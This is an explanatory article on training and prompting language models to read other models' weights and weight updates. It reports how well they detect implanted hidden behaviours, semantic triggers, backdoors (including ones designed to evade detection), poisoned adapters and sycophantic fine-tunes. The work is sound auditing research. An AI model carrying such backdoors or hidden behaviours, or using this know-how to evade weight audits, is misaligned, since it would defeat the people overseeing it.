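A more sensitive test shows that the reader picks up some information specific to the matching update. Chen and colleagues measured the probability the reader assigned to the correct description with the matching update mounted, with no update, and with an update for another item of the same type. Compared with no update, the matching one reduced the loss by 0.223 per token and the wrong one by 0.097. So more than two fifths of the benefit comes from having any real update mounted. The remaining 0.126 makes each token of the correct description about 13% more probable. Over a 30-token description, this multiplies the probability by about 40, which is far too little to make the reader produce the description unprompted.

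The signal may have other uses. Chen and colleagues also used the reader's gradients to edit the original model, raising its refusals of harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%.

### Introspection or translation?

A describing adapter might learn which changes in a network's activations go with which English descriptions. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model might already represent its own behaviour in a form it could report, and the adapter might do little more than trigger that report.

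The best evidence for the second view is how small an adapter can be. Shenoy and colleagues' standard adapter for Qwen3-14B has rank 16 and changes every layer, but a rank-1 adapter in a single layer still achieved 68.9% of the standard adapter's performance. Even one fixed list of numbers, added to the residual stream at layer 20, made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter, though from a low starting point. This list is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it contains nothing about any particular one, and the content of the reports must come from the fine-tuned model itself.

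Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a model trained to add a safety warning to every sentence. The logit lens shows which words a layer's activations would favour if that layer were the last. Without an adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers but faded before the final layer. With an adapter, they lasted to the final layer and appeared in the answer. This was a single example, but it fits the idea that the adapter strengthens a signal already present in the model.

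However, a model can give a correct report without any knowledge of itself. The August 2026 post *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* describes an outside test of the published Llama adapter. The test replaced the adapter with a list of numbers, extracted from unrelated role-play, that pushes the model towards talking like a spy. The model detected about as many implanted behaviours with these numbers as with the adapter.

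One of its successes shows how this can happen. The model had been fine-tuned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. When asked whether anything about its answers was unusual, it replied that its explanations "circle back to the initial point", and ended by bringing the conversation "full circle". The reply displayed the behaviour at least as much as it described it. The test was small, and the adapter may still make fewer false claims than the spy version.

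Goel and colleagues' guess about triggers is consistent with this explanation. If an adapter works by bringing out a version of the behaviour and getting the model to name it, the adapter should find topics, quirks and missing refusals but miss triggers, ciphers and underlying aims, which don't show up in what a model writes. This matches most of the successes and failures so far, although no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

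Some of what the adapter contributes clearly comes from its training set, including a bias towards certain kinds of report. When Shenoy and colleagues added the benign role-play models to the training of a Llama adapter, its rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because the added models biased it towards reporting harmless behaviour. The borrowed password story and the behaviours invented for unaltered models also come from the training set. In the outside test, correct reports nearly disappeared when the experimenters wrote a misleading opening for the model's answer, though this also misled the model without the adapter.

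Yoshida and colleagues traced the final judgement of "safer" or "riskier" by swapping activations between runs. The judgement depended mostly on the output of the base model's own weights in the late layers, and less on the adapter. So the base model plays a large part in turning the weight update into an answer, but the same would be true of a good translator built on a language model. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense, which would require evidence of privileged access.

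## Feeding weights to a language model as input vectors

A transformer turns each token of its prompt into a vector, but its layers will process any vector of the right length, even one that didn't come from a token. An experimenter can therefore insert vectors computed from another network's weights, add a question in English, and train the model to answer it. Unlike in mounting, this reader model never runs with the weight update applied, so the update can't disturb the model's behaviour.

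The main constraint is how many weights fit in the prompt. According to iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, the longest prompt that Llama-3.1-8B accepts would hold only 6.7% of the model's own weights, even with 4,096 weights packed into each position. Researchers have fed in either a small part of a large model's weight update or all the weights of a tiny model.

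### From a weight update to 5,376 vectors

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues trained language models to read the main directions of a weight update. The documentation for one published reader, *LoRAcle*, describes the full method. *LoRAcle*'s base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights in 48 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token.

Each layer has seven types of weight matrix. Five take their input from the residual stream: the query, key and value matrices of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The other two, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix, write results back to the stream. The recipe keeps the input directions of the updates to the first five and the output directions of the updates to the other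 two. This makes every direction a vector of 2,048 numbers in the residual stream, even though the matrices have different shapes.

To find the directions, a program calculates

G = ΔWᵀΔW = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A

for a matrix that reads from the stream, or

G = ΔWΔWᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ

for one that writes to it. It then takes the 16 eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) These are the same singular directions that W2T extracts, and the square roots of the eigenvalues are the singular values. In the earlier rank-1 example, B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (1, 3), so BᵀB is 20 and

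G = [20 60; 60 180].

The only non-zero eigenvalue of G is 200. The input direction is (0.32, 0.95) and the strength is √200, or 14.1, as before. The equivalent pair (4, 8) and (0.5, 1.5) gives the same G, so using G removes the ambiguity in B and A.

With 16 directions for each of 7 matrix types in 48 layers, the reader receives 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 vectors. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so its updates give 4,480 vectors. Each layer of the 30-billion-weight model also has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The program adds up the experts' G matrices rather than averaging their updates first, which would make most of the changes cancel out and weaken the signal about a hundredfold.

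This compression drops the weaker directions, and each vector it keeps describes only the input or output side of the update. For a matrix that reads from the stream, rotating the update's outputs does not change G, so the vectors show which inputs the update responds to but not how it changes the matrix's output for those inputs.

### Inserting the vectors

The reader's prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens in 16 numbered groups, starting with the strongest directions. The reader processes the prompt as usual until an early layer, where the program adds one vector at each placeholder:

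h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ v̂ᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the residual stream at placeholder i, ‖hᵢ‖ is its length, and v̂ᵢ is the direction scaled to length 1. If hᵢ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the direction (0.32, 0.95) is multiplied by 5 before it is added, which gives about (4.6, 8.7). The added vector is always as long as hᵢ. A much shorter vector might have no noticeable effect on later layers, and a much longer one could overwhelm everything else at that position. The scaling also removes the singular values, so the reader receives the order of the directions by strength but not the strengths.

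Matching the size does not work for every model. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, the account ceselder reports that, at matched size, the project's reader for Olmo-3.1-32B gave answers that did not depend on which update's vectors it received. Doubling the inserted vectors fixed this. Olmo's attention blocks read the residual stream without first rescaling it, whereas Qwen's rescale it.

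An ordinary question follows the vectors, such as "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?" The reader consists of the base model and a describing adapter of about 214 million weights. Training adjusts only the adapter, to make the correct answer more likely. The prompt introduces the vectors as "a weight update applied to you", but the reader is a separately trained copy of the target's base model and doesn't contain the update, so its answers are not self-reports.

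### Why the reader needs the same base model

A direction in the residual stream has a meaning only within one model's coordinates. If someone rotated every vector in a model's residual stream and adjusted all the matrices to match, the model would give the same outputs, but the direction it uses for asthma, for example, would be a different list of numbers. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favor one rotation over another, so two separately trained models end up with different coordinates.

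A reader made from the target's base model avoids this problem, because fine-tuning usually changes the coordinates very little. The reader's later layers already turn many of the inserted directions into concepts and words. *LoRAcle* warns that vectors from another base model won't work. Often they would also be the wrong length, since Qwen3-14B's residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token instead of 2,048. A developer therefore has to train a new reader for every base model.

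### Training on ordinary documents

Mounted readers learned from models whose behaviours researchers had designed and described one at a time. *LoRAcles* uses labels that take less work to produce. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained adapters on small sets of ordinary web documents, then trained the reader to answer questions about those documents. This let them use up to 100,000 adapters.

In the training data published with *LoRAcles*, each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 documents, with one to three passes over them. One was trained on a page of asthma advice, and the correct description mentions inhaler technique and mopping floors instead of sweeping them. Another was trained on pages about aquarium cleaning and cloud computing, and the answer has to list both. Some questions reveal a lot about the answer. For example, one asks which organisms and cave features the model would describe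 when discussing the Angelfish Blue Hole, an underwater cave near Great Exuma Island. A language model could produce a plausible answer to this question without using the vectors.

### The swap control

Experimenters measure how much the vectors contribute by keeping the question and the correct answer but swapping in another adapter's vectors. If the reader uses only the question, its loss should stay the same. The table shows the loss per token of the correct answer, for adapters that were not used to train the readers. The first row comes from *LoRAcle*, the second from the Olmo reader, and the third from ceselder's *LoL LoRAcle v3 (2-Q + fineweb mix)*, which used adapters trained on ordinary language tasks.

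| Reader's base model | Adapters tested | Right vectors | Random vectors | Another adapter's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 181 | 1.80 | 2.49 | 2.68 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 150 | 1.93 | – | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1.24 | – | 1.67 |

The first reader gives a typical token of the correct answer a probability of about 17% when it receives the right vectors, 8% when it receives random vectors, and 7% when it receives another adapter's vectors. Another adapter's vectors are worse than random ones because the reader uses them and describes the wrong documents. For Chen and colleagues' mounted reader, however, even a wrong update lowered the loss.

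The control shows that the reader uses the vectors, but it doesn't show how much detail the reader gets from them. Two adapters picked at random usually concern different subjects. A reader that detected only the subject would do much better with the right vectors than with swapped ones, because it could predict medical words in one answer and legal words in another. Swapping adapters trained on different documents about the same subject would be a harder test.

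### Finding hidden behaviours

*LoRAcles* reports better results than any earlier method on AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with implanted behaviours. The scores of published readers for Qwen3-14B vary considerably with how the readers are trained and how the results are counted. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* (ceselder) describes a reader for updates of varying rank. *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* (ceselder) added adapters that make a model imitate one of about 11,000 personas. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) added reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores the reader's answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

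| Reader | Test models described correctly at least once | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-rank reader | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| With persona adapters | 72.8% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |

The dynamic-rank reader gave six answers per model and was right at least once for 27 of the 56 models, but about seven in eight of its answers were wrong. The last column therefore matters more to an auditor, and by that measure reinforcement learning produced a far more useful tool.

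The 56.0% is not directly comparable to the roughly 20% that Boëlle and colleagues reached with a mounted reader for the same base model, because the two tests used different questions and training sets. ceselder also found that scoring against loosely worded descriptions of the hidden behaviours raises the results by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The published figures are probably slightly too high as well, because ceselder picked the best version of each reader by its test scores. The share of triggers that the reader could name at least once fell from 60% for the version in the last row to 35% five training rounds later.

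This approach still improves most clearly on earlier ones in identifying triggers. Goel and colleagues' mounted reader never recovered a trigger, though the triggers it was tested on were arbitrary digits. *LoRAcles* describes its readers as the first tool with more than trivial success at naming triggers defined by meaning. The reader trained with reinforcement learning made four attempts at each of 20 such triggers. It named 12 of them at least once, and 30% of its answers were right. The input directions may help because they show what the update reacts to, including the trigger.

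More training adapters help, but only slightly. In *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, using ten times as many adapters raised the share of correct AuditBench answers from 4.8% to 9.8% but lowered the share of correct trigger answers from 15.0% to 6.2%. How the adapters are made seems to matter at least as much. ceselder first trained the persona adapters only on text the persona had written. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 11,000 lowered the share of AuditBench models described at least once from 59.4% to 52.3%. When the adapters instead learned the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens at every step, the share rose from 67.0% to 72.8%. These probabilities contain much more information about the persona than the single token it chose, and probably leave a clearer trace in the weights.

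A behaviour usually spans more than one direction. The dynamic-rank reader described 8.9% of the test models correctly at least once when given only the strongest direction from each matrix, 28.6% when given eight directions, and 35.7% when given 16 or 32. The results are noisy, since the same reader with 32 directions scored 48.2% when tested in the format used during training.

### What these readers get wrong

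The readers often invent claims, and they tend to get details wrong even when they identify the subject correctly. *LoRAcle* reliably recovers what field a fine-tuned model learned about, but can attach the wrong name to a correct event. The Olmo reader identified that one adapter had learned about stone-crushing machinery, and correctly mentioned jaw crushers, granite and gravel production, but it can change the names of particular people, places or products.

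The input format may be partly responsible. To store a fact, an update has to connect something it detects, such as an event, to something it outputs, such as a name. The reader receives the detecting and output directions as separate lists, with no record of how they pair up. It may therefore identify an event and several names but have to guess how they go together.

The readers also report only the most noticeable changes, which limits them to models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. For example, ceselder found that none of several readers detected a finance-related case of emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in general. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had some success with other subtle changes. Their readers detected subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated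 to it, and could describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning.

### Reading every weight of a tiny transformer

A reader that is given only weight updates can't describe the base model. Kabra and colleagues therefore gave the raw weights of complete transformers to a separate model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Each target transformer has one layer, takes four tokens as input and sorts them into ten classes. It has about 2,000 weights, not counting the token embeddings, which Qwen doesn't receive.

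The reader and the targets share no coordinates, so the reader has to learn a translation. A trained linear layer P turns each row w of a weight matrix, 8 or 16 numbers long, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a label vector τ marks which matrix the row comes from:

t = Pw + τ.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the reader could use these numbers by training it to multiply a matrix W by a vector h and identify which entry of the result was largest. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, the chance level for ten options, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the labels, it never learned the task.

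Next, the reader had to calculate the result of a whole feed-forward block,

h + W₂ GELU(W₁h),

where GELU is a simple fixed function, and predict the class. Its accuracy stopped at 45%. The reason was the h at the start of the formula. The block adds its result to h instead of replacing it, so h alone often reveals the class. A classifier that saw only h, and none of the block's weights, got 45.1% right. The reader had found this shortcut and made little use of the weight matrices.

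Splitting up the calculation solved the problem. For each run of the target, the reader runs five times and does one matrix multiplication each time, while ordinary code does the remaining steps and passes on the results. This system predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99.0% accuracy. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that a computer can multiply a matrix by a vector without any training. The result shows that a language model can accurately use weights it receives as vectors, but it couldn't combine the steps by itself.

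### Detecting backdoors from raw weights

To audit models, Kabra and colleagues trained a new reader to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a model has dead neurons or an unusually strong pathway through its attention block. They trained it on about 4,400 small transformers, many with harmless oddities such as added noise or enlarged matrices. None had a backdoor, meaning a trigger token that makes the model output a class chosen by an attacker, but some had learned a similar link between a particular token and a particular class.

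The test used 50 normal transformers and 50 with backdoors. The reader answered 13 of the questions about each transformer, and Kabra and colleagues combined the answers into one suspicion score. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The result was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

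Flagging models requires a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored models, the reader also flagged 20% of the normal ones. In a collection of 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch about nine and falsely flag 198, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models would have a backdoor. The reader could shorten the list of models to examine, but it isn't accurate enough to determine which ones to reject.

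The AUROC of 0.93 is for one type of backdoor, with the trigger in the first position. It fell to 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table compares the reader model with the best hand-made statistic that Kabra and colleagues tried.

| Type of backdoor | Best hand-made statistic | Language-model reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Designed to evade detection | 0.80 | 0.82 |
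| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic targets one pathway through the attention block, and does little better than chance on backdoors that use another pathway or barely change the weights. On the types the statistic was made for, the reader never leads by much, but it is more consistent overall. Backdoored models that it misses can still score like normal ones. One got a suspicion score of −56.5, slightly lower than the −55.5 of a typical normal model.

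It is unclear how much the language model adds. A simple classifier on the reader's early layers already reached 0.88 on the first type of backdoor, and Kabra and colleagues did not compare the reader with a smaller network trained on the same examples. The ability to simulate a transformer did not help overall. The AUROC on the mixed set fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when training started from the weights of the reader that had learned to multiply matrices.

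### Recovering documents from adapters

The document-recovery test of Swadha and colleagues requires the reader to write out the whole instruction document, or "skill", behind an adapter. This is stricter than asking for a short answer, which can be right about the subject and still miss everything an auditor needs.

In the version closest to *LoRAcles*, a trained encoder turned the complete adapter into a short list of vectors, and a language model wrote the document from those vectors and some keywords and example lines. This recovered 22.7% of the key instructions. The score was still 22.5% when the encoder received the wrong adapter but the language model got the right keywords and lines, so the vectors contributed almost nothing.

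Swadha and colleagues put this in numbers with a version of the swap control:

gap = (1/|s|) [log p(s | right adapter) − log p(s | wrong adapter)],

where |s| is the number of tokens in the document s. Multiplying the gap by |s| and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

| What the writer receives | Loss, right adapter | Loss, wrong adapter | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the trained encoder | 1.220 | 1.221 | about 1 |
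| Keywords found in the weights | 1.292 | 1.375 | about 120 |
| Keywords and similar lines from other documents | 1.271 | 1.398 | about 180 |
| The adapter mounted on the writer | 0.323 | 3.936 | about 5,210 |

Just naming one of the 11,000 training documents would take 13.4 bits. The weights contain that much information, because another encoder, trained only to match adapters with documents, picked the correct document out of 237 for all 37 test adapters.

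The keywords come from a fixed calculation. Swadha and colleagues found that adapters for different skills are mostly alike, with only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of their squared weights) specific to the skill. They subtracted the average adapter and used the logit lens to find which words the remaining directions make more likely. Of the top 40 words, 73% appeared in the adapter's own document and 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%.

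The encoder's gap is 0.001 per token, compared with 0.88 for the first *LoRAcle* reader. The *LoRAcle* reader gets thousands of vectors in its own coordinates and answers short questions, whereas this writer gets a few vectors in a code it has to learn and must produce a whole document. No experiment shows which difference matters most. When there were only eight training adapters, the encoder's vectors did carry the whole document, so they have enough capacity, but the skill did not generalize.

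Mounting works even better with adapters trained to recite their documents. The mounted writers recovered 72–80% of the instructions from these adapters at rank 16 and 92% at rank 64. For a second set of 41 skills, the documents recovered from rank-64 adapters improved a model 85–91% as much as the originals did.

Adapters trained only on behaviour are the more common and harder case. They provided about half of the improvement when attached to the model, so they had learned much of the skill, but documents written from them provided none. For these adapters, Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the model with and without the adapter and writes instructions based on the differences. They tested it on a text game about household chores, in which the base model won 25% of games and the adapted model won 81%. The base model won 58% with the agent's instructions, but it also won 52%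 with instructions written from an unrelated adapter, so most of the advice was common sense about chores.

The adapter mattered when its behaviour was impossible to guess. Two further adapters had each learned an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's instructions included the right habit in 10 of 12 attempts, while agents that saw only the base model or expert games never found it. When Swadha and colleagues looked for the inventory habit in the weight update with the logit lens, "inventory" was the top word, but it was also the top word for an adapter without the habit. In the activations, the word ranked first for the adapter with the habit and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results.

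## Asking general-purpose models to read weights printed as text

The language models in the previous section needed special training before they could use weights as input. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) skipped this training. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, pasted them into a prompt, and asked GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, what the networks did. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, and they call all three tasks weight-space programming. None of the networks in these experiments was Astra itself or a copy of it.

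### What Astra had to work with

Astra read printed numbers in only some of the experiments. For larger targets it wrote Python code that did calculations on the weights, and received the results. In some cases it could also run the target. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that these are different techniques, and sorts the experiments by what Astra could use:

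| Task | Weights in the target | Reads printed weights | Uses Python | Runs the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Yes | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Yes | No | No | Success rises from 0% to 100% |
| Find a text model's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No | All correct |
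| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | 270 million | No | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | No | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model's maths | 0.8 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Score rises from 7.9% to 48.1% |

So the evidence that Astra can understand a network just by looking at its numbers comes from the first three rows, where the targets are tiny. In the other rows, Astra worked much as a human researcher with a computer would.

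### Reading a game from the first layer

The four game networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a grid of 10 × 10 cells. For each cell, a network receives five numbers, which represent the player's piece, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 units, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights are in the first layer. Astra named all four games without being given a list of options.

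The prompt explained what each input stood for, which makes the first layer almost a picture of the game. Take the 32 weights that connect one input to the units, and calculate their overall size:

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²).

Weights on an input that is always zero get no training signal, while those on an input that affects the score often grow large. In Breakout, the large weights for the player's piece lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated the sizes of the weights with three lines of Python, drew them as heat maps, and argues that a person could recognize at least three of the games from the maps. Astra did the equivalent without a calculator, which is impressive arithmetic but fairly simple analysis.

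Smaller models can also read weights printed as text. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the same prompts to an open model with 27 billion weights. It identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

The image generators offer a similar shortcut, this time in the last layer. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that this layer connects each hidden unit to pixels, so its weights already resemble pictures of the shapes. Astra correctly identified circles, squares and triangles, but drew them all as outlines instead of the filled shapes the networks generate.

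*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the game-reading test with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Both models identified the games almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled the weights, so their answers depended on the weights and not just on the wording of the prompt. However, Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly reading the input layer.

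### A replication with rules fixed in advance

Takehi and colleagues made one to four attempts at most of the reading tasks, and reported neither grading rules nor controls. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated all eight of their experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. For each experiment, Kundu wrote down what would count as a correct answer before the first attempt. Kundu also included ten networks with random, untrained weights to test whether Claude would guess a game or dataset for them. Claude recognized all ten as untrained.

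In the main reading test, the targets played real Atari games. All of them had 128 inputs, one for each byte of the console's memory, and 18 outputs, so the shape of a network revealed nothing about which game it played. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts:

| Game | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 |

Claude first found the bytes with unusually large weights, and its picks matched Kundu's own calculation almost exactly. It then had to work out what those bytes stored. For Pong and Breakout, it recalled published maps of the console's memory and used them to identify bytes correctly, such as byte 99, which holds the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes just as well but didn't recall a map that fitted them. Freeway was easier because the player mostly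 needs to move up, and every action that included upward movement had a large positive bias. Claude's stated confidence was a useful guide here, averaging 0.71 for correct answers and 0.23 for wrong ones.

A test on four simple control tasks went badly, partly because of how Kundu disguised them. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs until every network had eight inputs and four outputs, which is the normal shape for LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A second version used ten inputs and five outputs, which matched a different benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

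The other seven answers in the second version were correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned unused inputs. In one of them, Claude worked out that training never changes the weights of an unused input, found which weights were still in their original arrangement, and counted six inputs in use. From this it identified Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. So Claude could analyse the weights, but it usually relied on the familiar shape instead.

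### Copying heads

Astra and Claude did their most convincing analysis on small text models, using Python. Each attention block in a transformer has several heads. A copying head, also called an induction head, continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "AB" and later another "A", the head attends to the "B" that followed the first "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next.

Each of Kundu's text models has 24 heads and processes one character at a time. Kundu removed the layers that turn characters into vectors and vectors back into characters, so Claude couldn't run the models on text. The rules also forbade running any part of them on made-up inputs. But the products of a head's weight matrices still contain evidence of what it does. One product determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. A copying head also depends on an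 earlier head that records at each position which character came before it. Claude multiplied the matrices of different heads together to find pairs that could work this way, and compared the results with those for random matrices. Elhage and colleagues published this method in 2021.

To check the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random text and measured where each head attended. Every model had one clear copying head, and Claude's list included it in all 15 runs. Claude sometimes listed too many heads. For the Python model, it named the same four heads every time, and three of them hardly copied. Astra's lists in the original study matched the measured heads exactly.

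Even if Claude and Astra recalled a published method, they still had to calculate which heads did the copying, because nobody had published a description of these particular networks.

### Languages and sycophancy

Kundu's clearest failure involved the same text models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers for the English model are no evidence that it identified the language from the weights. It did make useful estimates, that the Python model used about 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38. But it reconciled every estimate with English and never considered Japanese.

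Astra had named the right language in all six attempts, choosing from three candidates. Random guessing would do this once in 729 times, or once in 27 if the two attempts on each model count as one. Astra's confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62, according to Maier. Its result is hard to compare with Claude's because Claude had no list of candidates, and a list that includes Japanese may greatly help a model that wouldn't otherwise name it.

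Claude did better than Astra at identifying sycophantic models. Both received pairs of fine-tuned language models with 270 million weights each, one trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six attempts. Astra failed in all four attempts that used only calculations on the weights. When it could run the models and look at their attention patterns, it succeeded on all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

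Claude's task may have been easier. Kundu supplied the models' vocabulary and the vectors for each token, so Claude could calculate how strongly each head copied answer labels such as "A" or "B". The sycophantic models had learned to copy these labels from the user's suggestion. There were also only three pairs, and Claude named the same head both times for each pair, so its six successes amount to about three independent ones. The heads it named from the weights all failed Kundu's attention test, but those it named after seeing attention patterns all passed.

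### A worked case: photographs in the wrong order

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested when a model relies on memory instead of analyzing the weights. Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, received all the weights of image classifiers as text, about 125,000 per network. Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes always come in the same order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at outputs 2 to 7. Claude named CIFAR-10 for both, with 90% and 92% confidence.

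Claude had good evidence that the classes formed two groups. In each network, seven hidden units had weights of one sign to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and of the opposite sign to the other six. But this pattern doesn't show which class each output represents. Claude could have identified the individual classes by following visual features from the pixels to the outputs, or by remembering the standard order.

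To tell these explanations apart, Ahmed moved the four vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and renumbered the labels to match. The network still classified 82.37% of the test images correctly.

| Output | Actual class | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude found the group 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it was reading the output weights. It then concluded that the groups matched the standard order and interpreted nine pairs of related classes, all wrongly. For example, it mistook the automobile and truck classes for deer and horse. It was still 72% confident that the dataset was CIFAR-10.

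In a second control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays, and its accuracy fell to 7.78%, slightly below chance. Claude correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and lowered its confidence to 45%. But its best guess was still CIFAR-10, partly because that dataset is so common, and it didn't detect the scrambling. Claude also wrote that the weights supported "colour natural images", based on differences between colour channels that are nearly as common in scrambled weights as in trained ones.

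The controls in these studies remove different kinds of information:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Everything training produces | The network's shape and the prompt | Whether the reader invents a purpose |
| Reordered hidden units | The order of units inside the network | The function | Whether the answer depends on an arbitrary order |
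| Reordered outputs | The position of each class | The function, apart from the numbering | Whether class names come from the standard order |
| Scrambled values | Which weight belongs to which connection | The shape and the range of values in each array | Whether the answer needs the learned connections |

Reordering the outputs is the more informative of Ahmed's two controls, because a reader that could follow the features would still get the classes right. Scrambling destroys the evidence for every reader, so it can only show how a reader performs without any. Kundu's control with reordered hidden units was also weak, because Claude looked mainly at the overall size of the weights leaving each input, which doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

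Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, including both of these controls, and no second person checked the scoring. But networks trained on less famous images gave similar results. Claude mistook Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said with 70% confidence that its classes were animals. Claude labelled the output for trees "frog" because a feature that responds to green increased that output.

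### Analysis or memory?

Both explanations are partly right, and how much each one accounts for depends on the question. Claude and Astra are good at questions they can answer with a short calculation, such as which inputs matter, which outputs go together or which heads copy. Claude could also estimate how long a network had trained. Some layers keep a running average that starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at every training step. Claude found values near 0.73, which is about 0.9³, and correctly inferred three steps.

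A model reading a network's weights can rely on memory when asked what the training data showed. An image classifier's weights contain no class names, so the model has to match patterns in them to something it already knows. This works for CIFAR-10 and Pong, but the model can answer correctly without understanding the network. Ahmed's networks are more informative when their classes come from an unfamiliar dataset or are in an unfamiliar order, because memory and analysis then give different answers.

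The middle of the network is the hardest part. In Ahmed's tests, Claude usually reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the ones between. Following signals through 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible in a single reply, though nobody tested this directly. Kabra and colleagues' trained reader also failed when it had to combine several steps of a calculation at once. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tests the effects of computation and weight access separately, using clinical prediction networks with 105 to 38,401 weights. The readers get the weights without tools, the weights with a calculator, or a calculator with only the network's predictions. As the title indicates, the study credits the calculator rather than access to the weights.

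Memory is of little use to an auditor looking for a fault that nobody has seen before. Goworek and colleagues had Astra look for tampered models using only the printed weights. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the tampering took place during a small language model's original training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from later fine-tuning. It also recognized harmful adapters in 23 of 32 cases. It could not name the trigger or explain what the tampering made the model do in any of these tests.

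### Repairing a network by replacing it

A successful repair does not prove that the reader understood the original network. Astra received the weights of a controller that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it got stuck, along with a recording of one failure. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Kundu gave Claude a similar problem, in which a car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. The original network always pushed right and never escaped. All five of Claude's repairs worked in at least 99.9% of the test runs, and its diagnosis was correct. But every repair turned one hidden unit into a detector of the car's direction,

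tanh(1000v),

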